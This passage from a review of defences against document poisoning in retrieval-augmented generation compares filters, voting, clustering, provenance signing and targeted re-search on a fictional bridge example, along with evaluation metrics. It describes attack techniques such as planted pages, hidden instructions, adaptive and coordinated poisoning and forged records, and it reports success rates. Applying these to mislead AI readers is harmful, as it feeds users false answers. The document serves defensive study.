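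If two pages are planted and four genuine pages give 1934, the largest consistent set is those four pages. The system can find such a set by trying every combination of documents. Twenty documents have about a million combinations, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

The method keeps exactly the genuine documents if the entailment model makes no mistakes, the genuine documents all agree, and fewer than half of the documents are planted. Shen and colleagues also proved a weaker result for an imperfect entailment model. The chance of keeping any planted document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the error rates stay below certain limits. For small sets, they ran simulations in which the entailment model wrongly found contradictions in 5 percent of genuine pairs and missed 20 or 40 percent of the contradictions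 with planted documents. The chance of keeping a planted document stayed near zero up to about three planted documents out of 10, or seven out of 20.

The proof assumes that the entailment model's errors are independent. An attacker could probably break this assumption, because wording that hides a planted page's contradiction with one genuine page may also hide its contradictions with all similar pages.

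The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and one planted document among ten. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then with the planted document ranked first, then with it ranked last. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives a language model's rating, out of 100, of generated biographies.

| Method | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
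|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77, 45, 55 | 66.6, 58.6, 63.6 | 81.0, 75.2, 72.9 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71, 67, 68 | 60.4, 58.0, 58.8 | 61.2, 60.9, 64.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76, 70, 76 | 66.0, 64.2, 65.8 | 80.1, 79.3, 79.9 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well as ordinary RAG. Its advantage over RobustRAG is largest for biographies, where a list of keywords leaves out most of what the reader needs. RobustRAG's biographies were about as good under attack as without one, but worse than those ordinary RAG wrote under attack.

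ReliabilityRAG's accuracy also fell more slowly than RobustRAG's as the attacker added documents. In a test where every genuine document contained the answer, Shen and colleagues replaced the four lowest-ranked of ten documents with ones carrying hidden instructions. Accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52 percent with ReliabilityRAG and about 26 percent with RobustRAG.

### Rank as a sign of reliability

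For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples of documents, answers from each sample and then looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn. In the tests with 50 documents, each rank had 90 percent of the weight of the rank above it.

The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the document's rank. When Shen and colleagues tested a document with hidden instructions on RealtimeQA, the attack succeeded on about 22 percent of questions when the document ranked first and about 1 percent when it ranked last. RobustRAG, which ignores rank, did better when the document ranked first.

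Preferring high ranks makes sense if the search engine considers a site's reputation, because an attacker then has to work harder to reach the top. It makes much less sense with a retriever that measures only similarity to the question. In the earlier three-document example, the planted page about the bridge ranked above the county register, so the attacker would win any tie. The tests don't show how often this would happen, because the researchers chose the planted document's position.

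Shen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the contradiction test. The planted document led the reader to name both the correct and the false answer, which the entailment model rarely marks as contradicting the correct one. When ranked first out of 50, the document ended up in the chosen set for 72.4 percent of questions, compared with 61.4 percent for the ordinary attack. Yet accuracy was slightly higher against the adaptive attack, at 57.8 percent compared with 55.2 percent, apparently because a document that also names the correct answer is less likely to make the reader choose the false one. This trick gave the attacker no net benefit, but a document that evades the contradiction test without naming the correct answer could work better.

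### A majority among vectors

Running the reader model on each document separately is slow. Two defences from 2026 look for a majority among vectors instead of comparing separate answers.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible combination of, say, three retrieved documents and turns each combination into one long vector. It then looks for the smallest ball, centred on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. The combination at the centre represents the majority. The system averages the vectors of the documents in that combination, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and bases its answer on this average.

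The method assumes that combinations without any planted document are themselves a majority:

C(k − k′, n) > ½ · C(k, n)

where n is the number of documents in each combination and C again counts the possible combinations. This is a much stricter condition than having a majority of genuine documents. Ten pages about the bridge have 120 combinations of three. With one planted page, 84 of them are entirely genuine. With two, only 56 are, which is already less than half. With six planted pages, 4 combinations are entirely genuine and 20 are entirely planted.

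When the condition holds, Tan and colleagues can prove a limit on how far planted documents move the final vector. This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's, which covers the answer itself. A small movement could still change the answer from 1934 to 1951, because the year barely affects a page's vector.

In tests of PRA-RAG, the system retrieved eight documents, about a fifth of them planted, and Mistral 7B wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, the defence cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 46 to 1 percent and raised accuracy under attack from 26 to 62 percent, about the same as without an attack. Results were more mixed on HotpotQA, where PRA-RAG had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG (3 percent against 24) but answered fewer questions correctly (37 percent against 56). PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG on the same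 equipment.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model. It records that state for the question alone, h₀, and again with document i added, hᵢ, and treats the difference δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀ as the document's effect. Since all the documents share a subject, the system subtracts the average effect to leave what is distinctive about each one. It then finds the geometric median of these remainders, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers move this point much less than they would move an average. The system scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, and gives the reader model at most half of the documents, the ones with the smallest distances.

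Quan and colleagues prove that the selected documents are all genuine if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted, the genuine ones lie close together, and every planted one lies far enough from every genuine one. The proof depends mostly on the last assumption. They argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the model's internal state that an attacker can't easily remove, but they also state that this trace need not separate every false document from the genuine ones. For example, a genuine page about the bridge's designer could easily lie further from the county register than a planted page that copies the register and changes one date.

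RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 38 to 3 percent when one of ten documents was planted and Llama 3.1 8B was the reader. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy on MS MARCO from 86 to 72 percent with Llama but left it at 82 percent with Mistral 7B. With two planted documents, the attack success rate remained below 14 percent on all three benchmarks. With about four or more planted documents, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though six of the ten documents were still genuine when four were planted.

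Quan and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker generates several candidate documents and picks the one most likely to get past a particular step of the filter. The largest increase they highlight is on HotpotQA, from 8 to 11 percent. These attackers knew the method but couldn't query the model used to measure the documents' effects. The researchers leave open how the filter would fare against an attacker who could, which matters in practice because their default model, BGE-M3, is free to download.

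### When agreement looks suspicious

Unlike voting, which treats agreement as a sign of truth, *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of unusually similar documents as a sign that they may be planted. An attacker who uses the same model to generate five documents for the same question will probably produce very similar texts.

TrustRAG has two stages. The first uses k-means clustering, which groups items by distance, to divide the documents' vectors into two groups. If one group is dense and its documents also share many word sequences, the system removes it. The overlap test keeps the system from discarding genuine documents grouped with a lone planted one. In the second stage, the reader model writes out information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining documents, discards material that conflicts or looks malicious, and selects which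 source to answer from.

Zhou and colleagues increased the share of planted documents from 20 to 100 percent. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader.

| Defence | 20% planted | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
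| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

RobustRAG got steadily worse as the share of planted documents rose, as the bridge example would suggest. Clustering did worst at 20 percent, where there was only one planted document and so no group to detect, and much better once there were several. The two approaches therefore fail in nearly opposite conditions.

The results in the bottom row depend heavily on what the model learned in training. With only planted documents, TrustRAG answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, and those answers can't have come from the documents. The same model answered 70 percent correctly with no documents. It would have learned nothing about the Ostrel Bridge in training, so removing the planted pages would leave it with no answer.

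The model's memory also makes it hard to interpret the researchers' test with more varied documents. When they changed the planted texts' meaning, logic and style, the attack success rate stayed between 1 and 9 percent. But both stages of the defence were running, and the model reading the documents, Mistral Nemo 12B, could answer 70 percent of the questions from memory. The low rates therefore don't show that clustering still found the varied documents. Lee and Kim's six reworded passages shared few words with one another, so an overlap test like TrustRAG's might well fail to remove them.

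Shen and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that planted documents form their own cluster, since attackers have an incentive to make them resemble genuine ones. *ShieldRAG* (2026) adds that documents made with different attack methods share no consistent pattern, so a clustering filter has trouble removing all of them. *GuardRAG* (2026) still uses clustering. It retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and drops suspicious groups.

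### Honest documents that look coordinated

Like the filters for duplicates, clustering can flag honest reprints as an attack. Suppose the county issues a press release for the bridge's anniversary and six local websites reprint it with small changes. A clustering filter might remove all six and leave a planted page that someone wrote separately. A vote would instead give the press release too much weight by counting it six times.

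K-means also produces two groups even when nothing has been planted, so the system relies on its later tests to detect that neither group was planted. Zhou and colleagues found that, with no attack, clustering alone lowered accuracy from 71 to 65 percent on Natural Questions with Llama, and from 82 to 76 percent on HotpotQA with GPT-4o. These losses are moderate, but they could be larger on the web, which probably contains more reprints than standard benchmarks do.

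The strongest evidence that honest documents cluster comes from a defence that relies on it. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, report an average similarity of 0.82 between genuine documents, compared with 0.35 between planted and genuine ones. GRADA therefore moves documents up the list if they resemble the others. It builds a graph in which the weight of the connection between documents i and j is

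wᵢⱼ = max(sim(i, j) − α · [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

where α, usually 0.4, sets a penalty for resembling the question q. The penalty targets pages that repeat the question in order to rank well. GRADA then passes scores along the connections, much as Google's original PageRank method passed importance along web links:

sᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d · Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) · sⱼ

N is the number of documents and d is 0.85. A document scores highly if it is strongly connected to other high-scoring documents. In the tests, GRADA retrieved ten documents and passed the best five to the reader.

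With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reader, GRADA cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 55.7 to 3.0 percent on Natural Questions and from 59.0 to 10.0 percent on HotpotQA. It added only about 0.05 seconds per question, because it makes no extra calls to the reader. But it also lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 64.3 to 50.0 percent when there was no attack. The two passages needed to answer a HotpotQA question are often about different things, so they may have little in common, and GRADA may replace them with passages that are more alike.

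All these tests used a single planted document. Zheng and colleagues reason that an earlier step could merge near-identical planted texts into one, but it would miss reworded ones. With six similar planted pages about the bridge and four genuine ones, GRADA would probably move the planted pages to the top, while TrustRAG's first stage would be more likely to remove them. Six genuine pages could have the same similarity scores, and then GRADA would be right to promote them and TrustRAG's first stage would be wrong to remove them.

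### Limiting a document's influence inside the model

A second version of RobustRAG works inside the reader while it generates the answer. At each step, the reader predicts the next word from each document separately, which gives every possible word a probability between 0 and 1. The system adds these up across documents, as the voting rule does with votes, and takes the word with the highest total. A planted document can add at most 1 to any word's total, so if the leading word is ahead by more than k′, no k′ planted documents can replace it. For longer texts, the system requires a minimum lead and otherwise uses the word that the reader would have chosen without any documents.

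This version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 37 to 7 percent with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions when one of ten documents was planted. Without an attack, its biographies scored 71.2 for quality, compared with 64.8 for the keyword version and 78.4 for ordinary RAG. The system needs access to the reader's word probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, make a smaller change. In most language models, the internal representation of each word depends on all the words before it through a mechanism called attention. If the planted page comes before the county register in the prompt, it can therefore alter how the model represents the register's text. Their method, SDAG, blocks attention between documents. A word at position r can draw on an earlier word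 at position c only if

- c is in the task instructions,
- r is in the question or the answer, or
- r and c are in the same document.

SDAG stops the documents from affecting one another, but the question and the answer can still draw on every document, so it doesn't limit how much a planted page affects the answer. It has no guarantee like RobustRAG's, but it needs no extra calls to the reader.

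Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SDAG substantially reduced attack success and often improved accuracy under attack. With one planted document, it beat the two existing defences in the comparison. With several, combining SDAG with another defence worked best. SDAG lowered accuracy when there was no attack, because the models had learned to read documents together, but brief extra training restored it. SDAG requires control over the model's attention, so a company that uses a commercial model through an online service can't add it.

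In the same experiments, some attackers chose among several planted documents by how close each was to the genuine ones. The closer the planted document was, the more effective the attack. This is a serious problem for GRADA and RAGSentinel, which both identify planted documents by their distance from genuine ones. An attacker who copied the style and content of the county register and changed only the year would make the planted page harder to filter out and, on this evidence, more persuasive.

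## Defences that use origin, model knowledge or a further search

If every retrieved page that gives an opening year for the Ostrel Bridge comes from the attacker, comparing those pages cannot produce the correct year, 1934. The system needs information from outside those pages, such as what the reader model learned in training, a record of who supplied each page, or a document that the first search missed. The attacker has less control over these.

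### What the model already knows

In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a short passage about the question from memory before it uses the retrieved passages. It writes nothing if it has no reliable information. The system labels each passage as memory or retrieval. The model then groups passages that agree, drops irrelevant material, drafts an answer from each group and picks the most reliable one. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model bases this choice on source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and its own confidence.

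Neither a model's memory nor its search results are reliable enough to trust every time the two conflict. Wang's team ran Google searches for about 1,000 questions and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 19.2 percent of them correctly only with the search results or only without them. Memory was right in 47.4 percent of these conflicts and the search results in 52.6 percent. Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80 percent of them. The table shows the model's overall accuracy.

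| Questions | Memory only | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| Google queries (Natural Questions) | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| Obscure subjects (PopQA) | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |

These tests used ordinary search results, which were often poor but not written to target the question. *ShieldRAG* tests Astute RAG against PoisonedRAG, with GPT-4o as the reader.

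| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without any documents | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| Correct under attack, ordinary RAG | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Correct under attack, Astute RAG | 44% | 65% | 65% |
| Attack success, Astute RAG | 52% | 31% | 34% |

Astute RAG helped a lot, but GPT-4o would have done much better without the documents. Llama 3.1 8B could answer fewer of the questions from memory, yet the attack succeeded less often against it (19 to 32 percent). Being able to answer from memory is therefore not enough if the model switches to another answer when the documents disagree. The selection step may make this worse because it favors claims that appear often and agree with other passages, and several planted documents can easily outnumber one passage generated from memory.

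An attacker can also try to counter what the model remembers by naming the correct answer and rejecting it. The forged notice about the bridge, for example, would mention 1934 as the old date. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested single planted documents of this kind. They worked better than other single-document attacks on some models and worse on others. None of the five defences tested, including Astute RAG, stopped every attack in every setting.

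A model's memory is little help with private files or obscure subjects such as the bridge. If a fact has changed since training, memory holds the old value, so a model that relies on it will reject a true correction.

The model's memory can also contain the same error as the documents. In one of Wang's examples, the model's own passage and a retrieved page both named the wrong actor for a role in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Four other retrieved pages named the right one, and the system followed them. If an attacker had planted pages, most of the pages could have named the wrong actor. If the false page about the bridge had been online when a developer collected training text, the model's memory might agree with the page only because the model learned the claim from it.

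### Signed documents and trusted sources

A system can also judge a document by where it came from. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, compares a planted document to malicious code slipped into a software update, and borrows the software industry's remedy of signing each item. An approved document carries a record of its source, the time of signing and a hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits the text. The signer uses a private key to sign all three. The system keeps documents with a missing or forged signature out of the corpus.

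Sources also get a trust value τ, from 1.0 for official legal texts down to 0.1 for unsigned material that was already in the corpus. The retriever multiplies similarity by trust:

S′(Q, T) = S(Q, T) · τ(T)^α

The exponent α sets how much trust affects a document's score. In the earlier example with three documents, the planted page about the bridge had a similarity of 0.96 and the county register 0.93. If α is 1, the register has a trust value of 0.8 and the planted page has a trust value of 0.3, which Patil assigns to public comments, the register scores 0.74 and the planted page 0.29. For legal and medical questions, the system uses only documents with a trust value of at least 0.8.

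Patil tested the design on 500 passages and 200 questions, with 63 planted documents.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger of signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who also plants supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped all the attackers who lacked a key but none of the insiders who had one. The full system caught the insiders by comparing each new document with those it already trusted. One of its checks flags a new document that covers the same subject as an authoritative one but is not nearly identical to it. A genuine correction would also fit that description. Patil reports no false alarms, but the harmless questions in the test came from a general benchmark, so the result is little evidence of how the check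 would treat real amendments.

The comparison also depends on the trusted documents being clean. Attack success rose to 5.7 percent when 5 percent of the corpus was already poisoned, and to 12.9 percent when 10 percent was. An insider who changed single numbers in 20 existing documents succeeded 17.5 percent of the time, because the checks covered only new documents. Storing the hash of every approved document and rechecking it would expose such edits.

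Patil also derives a limit on attacks by people who can't forge signatures. If a share p of the corpus has valid signatures, then

ASR ≤ (1 − p) · ASR without the defence

This holds when p is 1, because the attacker has no way to plant material. For smaller values the argument is unconvincing, since it depends on an attack's success being proportional to the share of unsigned documents. Zou and colleagues needed to plant only five texts among 2.7 million for their attack to work. If a corpus is 90 percent signed but still accepts unsigned pages, an attacker can add a few about the Ostrel Bridge and may succeed as often as before.

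The evaluation was small, used simulated signatures, and didn't run a deployed language model from end to end. Most government documents have no signatures yet, although the US Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register. A rule that excluded unsigned pages would exclude nearly all of the open web.

### An approved list in the building-rules assistant

A company can get much of the benefit of signatures without using them by keeping a list of approved documents and their hashes. Three defences, including such a list, were tested on an assistant for UK building regulations. A filter based on the list pushes passages from unlisted documents so far down the ranking that they drop out of the answering model's prompt. The second defence compares numbers in the system's graph with a table of official values. The third, an entailment check, withholds an answer unless the cited passages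 support every sentence.

He ran the defences in all eight combinations. The attack used false claims about where a rule applies and targeted 72 of the 150 questions. The table shows five of the combinations, with refusals counted as wrong answers.

| Defence | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
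| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Table of official values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Entailment check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Approved list and entailment check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The defence in the last row had the lowest attack success, but it answered fewer than a quarter of the targeted questions and got fewer right than the system with no defence. Every combination with the entailment check refused 69 to 80 percent of targeted questions. In these tests the check never found that a passage contradicted an answer. It withheld answers because it couldn't confirm them, and it treated true answers much the same way.

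The table of official values had no measurable effect. It covered about half of the questions, and a false claim about where a rule applies doesn't contradict any number in it.

The approved list did not measurably reduce accuracy when there was no attack. In a separate test on the clean corpus, accuracy changed by 0.0 points, and the margin of error only just excluded a loss of five points, the limit He had set in advance. Every document in that corpus was on the list and so got the same trust score, which makes this result less impressive. A variant that compared the results with those of a different search path through the graph lost 32 points.

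He then added a genuine 2026 amendment to the corpus without putting it on the list, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, even though the filter should have made the questions nearly impossible to answer. It answered 16 correctly when the amendment was on the list and 3 when the amendment wasn't in the corpus.

A gap in the defence explains this. LightRAG's graph contains a written description of each thing and relation, which the program may merge from several documents without recording the text's origin. The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the reader through these descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could trace it.

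Planted text can take the same route. With only the approved list in place, the attack still succeeded in 5 of 216 answers, and none of the five cited a planted passage. He therefore recommends checking documents before indexing them. If a system indexes the false page about the bridge and filters it later, the graph's description of the bridge may already include "opened in 1951".

Excluding a document also seems to work better than labelling it. He cites an earlier study in which credibility labels cut the success of a graph attack from 89.2 to 45.7 percent. The reader model still received the planted text and often still relied on it.

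### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. If the county clerk copied the opening year wrongly, nobody else can correct it without invalidating the county's signature. An attacker who steals the clerk's password can also give a false year a valid signature.

Signatures, like other provenance records, also cannot establish that two sources are independent, because two signed pages may share an evidence root that neither names.

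An approved list also moves the decision about trust to whoever maintains it. He's filter did not judge content, so it could not distinguish a planted notice from a real amendment that nobody had registered yet. This matters most just after a rule changes, when users need the new document and the list may not include it. An honest local historian who publishes the right date on a personal website stays off the list permanently.

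### Keeping raw text away from the writer

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) limits what a planted document can do after retrieval. As the experiments on failed search tools also showed, a model can recognize bad evidence and then use it anyway. When Yu, Xing and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious material, attack success fell only from 34 to 24 percent. They think a model can't fully exclude the influence of a planted text it has read, so the model that writes the answer should never read it.

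They divide the work among four components, all run by language models:

1. The extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short claims, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a source. The false page about the bridge might become "Ostrel Bridge, opened in, 1951", without its persuasive wording.
2. The auditor receives only the claims and rejects the risky ones.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer from, too few, or in conflict.
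4. The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim c a risk score

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c))

S(c) is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with c. I(c) measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves c out. The auditor rejects any claim with a score above 0.65. If a planted page is the only one that gives 1951, its claim has no support and a large influence, say 0.9, so the claim scores 0.9 and the auditor rejects it.

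Yu's team tested 50 questions from each of five benchmarks, planting one document per question. Attack success fell from 27.5 percent with ordinary RAG to 2.1 percent with the team's defence, a reported reduction of 92.4 percent. With RobustRAG, the best of the other defences tested, 14.3 percent of attacks succeeded. In a separate test that removed one component at a time, average attack success rose from 6 percent to 41 percent without the auditor and to 29 percent without the gate.

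The samples are small, so chance can affect the results a lot. On SciFact, the benchmark of scientific claims, the attack success rate was 2.0 percent in the main run and 26.5 percent in a repeat with a different sample of 100 questions.

The system also answered only 60 percent of questions when there was no attack, and cost 2.8 times as much to run as ordinary RAG. Its answers were correct 78 to 86 percent of the time. That comes to about 49 percent of all questions answered correctly, compared with 53 percent for ordinary RAG. The loss is small, and the user gets a refusal where ordinary RAG would often have given a wrong answer.

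The risk score helps explain the refusals. If the county register is the only page that gives the bridge's opening year, its claim has no support and a large influence, just like the claim on a lone planted page. Both claims get the same score, so the auditor would reject the register's claim even though it is true and comes from a good source.

Several planted pages shift both parts of the score in the attacker's favor, because each claim has support from the others and leaving out any one of them barely changes the answer. When Yu's team planted documents that supported each other, 70.3 percent of the attempts passed the audit and 63.3 percent got through the whole system. Keeping the raw text from the synthesizer made no difference here, because the audit had approved the false claim before the synthesizer received it.

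Five planted documents worded as corrections of an earlier view succeeded on 26 percent of SciFact questions against an auditor with an extra check that used the model's own knowledge, compared with 62 percent against ordinary RAG. Yu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls several agreeing sources, the system needs evidence from outside the corpus, such as provenance. They note that the auditor could use this evidence without changes to the rest of the design.

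### Why searching again can make things worse

Searching again when the evidence conflicts may return more planted material. Planted pages rank well because their author wrote them for the user's question, so a query that repeats the question favors the same pages. If the system excludes the first results, the next ones may be further copies of the planted pages.

*ShieldRAG* describes a system that drafts a candidate answer from each retrieved document, writes a new query for each candidate, and searches again. It excludes the documents that produced the candidates, removes unsupported claims from the new results, and answers using what remains and the model's own knowledge. To test it, the researchers planted five documents for each question from Natural Questions and used Llama 3.1 8B as the reader.

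| Version | Second search returned planted text | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58% | 5% | 77% |
| First documents allowed back in | 96% | 19% | 64% |
| One candidate answer instead of several | not given here | 22% | 60% |
| No passage from the model's memory | not given here | 14% | 68% |

Even with the exclusion, more than half of the second searches returned planted text. The attacker had only five documents per question, so excluding some left fewer for the second search to find. Someone who planted 20 pages about the bridge would still have plenty left. The system also made nine model calls per question and took nearly five times as long as ordinary RAG.

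### Searching for a fact that separates the answers

*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) changes what the system searches for. The model lists the competing answers and what would have to be true for each. It then picks an unsettled premise that would separate them and writes a query for a record that could settle it. For example, the county should have inspected the bridge before the war if it opened in 1934, but could not have done so if it opened in 1951. A search for the county's bridge inspections of the 1930s could therefore settle the date, and pages written to match "What year did the Ostrel Bridge open?" would probably rank lower in that search.

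A short argument shows when this works. Suppose the retriever returns the r highest-scoring documents, and let d be the record that settles the question. If at least r planted copies score higher than d for the original question, repeating that question will never return d. Now take a query a for which d is among the top r and every planted copy x scores lower:

S(a, x) < S(a, d)

The attacker can then add any number of such copies without pushing d off the list, because none of them ranks above it. The argument doesn't apply if the attacker guesses the query and writes pages for it too, or if the record isn't in the corpus.

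Zhao's team tested the method on 48 invented cases about fictional people, archives and storage vaults, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each case began with several coordinated pages that gave the same false answer. An official record elsewhere in the corpus gave the right one. The system could make two searches and got three documents from each. For comparison, the same model wrote ordinary search queries under the same limits.

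| | Socrates-RAG | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 48 cases | 45 (93.8%) | 38 (79.2%) |
| Correct, one record needed | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct, two linked records needed | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |

The gain of 14.6 points is a difference of seven cases. Socrates-RAG succeeded in eight cases where the ordinary queries failed, failed in one where they succeeded, and had the same result in the other 39. An exact test gives p = 0.039, but if one of those eight cases had gone the other way, p would have been 0.18. The result is encouraging, but a larger test could easily find a smaller gain or none.

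All of the gain came from cases that needed two linked records. In seven of the eight wins, the first search found an official record that named an archive or a rule, and the model used that name in its second query. The ordinary queries stayed broad and returned more copies of the false claim. In smaller trials where the first documents already named the relevant rule or type of official source, the two methods did almost equally well. Socrates-RAG generated nearly twice as much text as the ordinary method.

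RobustRAG and TrustRAG got none of the 48 cases right, because they work only with the documents from the first search. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, while TrustRAG gave a wrong answer in half of the cases and abstained in the rest. The test shows that filtering can't recover a record that the system never retrieved. It was built around missing evidence, so the two defences may still be useful elsewhere.

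The planted pages in this test weren't designed to defeat Socrates-RAG, and one part of the method looks open to attack. The system answers only if a cited page contains an official record that connects the subject with the answer, or a chain of two such records. This check uses only the text of the pages, so a forged record with the right wording might pass. For the bridge, an attacker could plant a fake 1930s inspection report that mentions only a ferry at the site. Checking provenance would be more practical here than across a whole corpus, because the system would need to verify only the one or two records that decide the answer.

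## How to measure whether a defence withstands an attacker

Attack success rate counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can look strong just because it makes the system refuse questions. A system that refuses every question has a rate of zero. It never repeats the planted claim that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1951, but it also never gives the correct year, 1934.

None of the earlier defences reviewed in He's building-rules thesis was reported with a refusal rate alongside its attack success rate. In He's own tests, six of seven combinations of defences met the target for attack success. The combinations that included the entailment check did so mainly by refusing to answer, which lowered accuracy by 58 to 74 points when there was no attack.

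### Six numbers instead of one

Lee and Kim counted four outcomes for attacked questions: the attacker's answer, the correct answer, an abstention or some other error. The shares of these outcomes add up to 100 percent, so a defence can't lower one without raising another. A test also needs to measure accuracy without an attack and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unattacked questions on which the defence removes a document or withholds an answer. The table compares two invented defences with the same attack success rate.

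| Share of questions | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: attacker's answer | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Attack: correct answer | 25% | 70% | 15% |
| Attack: abstention | 5% | 15% | 75% |
| Attack: other error | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| No attack: correct answer | 80% | 78% | 30% |
| No attack: wrong answer | 15% | 14% | 4% |
| No attack: false alarm | – | 3% | 62% |

Suppose attackers target 100 of 10,000 questions, and both defences cut the number of times the attacker's answer gets through from 60 to 5. Across all 10,000 questions, A loses 153 correct answers and avoids 154 wrong ones, so its benefit and harm roughly cancel out if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. B loses 4,960 correct answers and avoids 1,149 wrong ones. If refusals do no harm, B is better than A only if a wrong answer does nearly five times as much harm as a correct one does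 good. A wrong answer may be that harmful when the question is about the width of an escape stair, but hardly when it is about the age of a bridge.

### Running each question four times

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran every question with and without planted passages, and in each case with and without a defence. Comparing the two attacked runs gives two counts. P is the number of questions on which the attacker's answer disappears when the defence is on, and J is the number on which it appears only when the defence is on. The net benefit is

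N = P − J

One evaluation used 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B as the reader. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG stopped 20 attacks that would have succeeded, but 20 others succeeded that would have failed without it. The attacker's answer therefore appeared in 60 of 100 responses with or without TrustRAG. Counting only prevented attacks would have shown 20 successes for TrustRAG, while comparing only the totals would have hidden that 40 answers had changed.

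Those counts came from a program that searched each response for the attacker's answer. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed pairs themselves, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 introduced cases, the response mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped overall, but it caused the attack to succeed on six questions.

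GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response endorsed the false answer. The table shows the results with one planted passage, scored first by text search and then by GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 35% | 64%, 42% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60%, 34% | 42%, 20% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72%, 61% | 70%, 55% |
| TrustRAG | 60%, 11% | 46%, 7% |

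On Natural Questions, RobustRAG does slightly better than TrustRAG when answers are scored by text search, but TrustRAG does much better when they are scored by the judge. TrustRAG probably loses points under text search because of its long explanations, whose median length was about 170 words on clean questions. The instruction to be cautious made the system worse under both scoring methods.

The judge agreed with human labels in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain in another 26. When there was no attack, it couldn't decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 HotpotQA responses were correct, so TrustRAG's effect on accuracy without an attack remains unknown. TrustRAG did clearly reduce endorsement of false answers.

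Combining the four runs into one figure can also mislead. On HotpotQA, text search found the attacker's answer 60 percent of the time under attack, with or without TrustRAG. Without an attack, TrustRAG raised that rate from 17 to 29 percent. The increase due to the attack therefore shrank from 43 to 31 points, an apparent improvement that comes entirely from worse results on clean documents.

The software used to run a test can change the result. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final responses, and the measured success rate of attacks against RobustRAG on HotpotQA was 23 percent. With the full responses, it was 60 percent. Dahal and Xiong also adapted all the defences to a common set-up, so their results may differ from those of the original versions.

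### Defences on common ground

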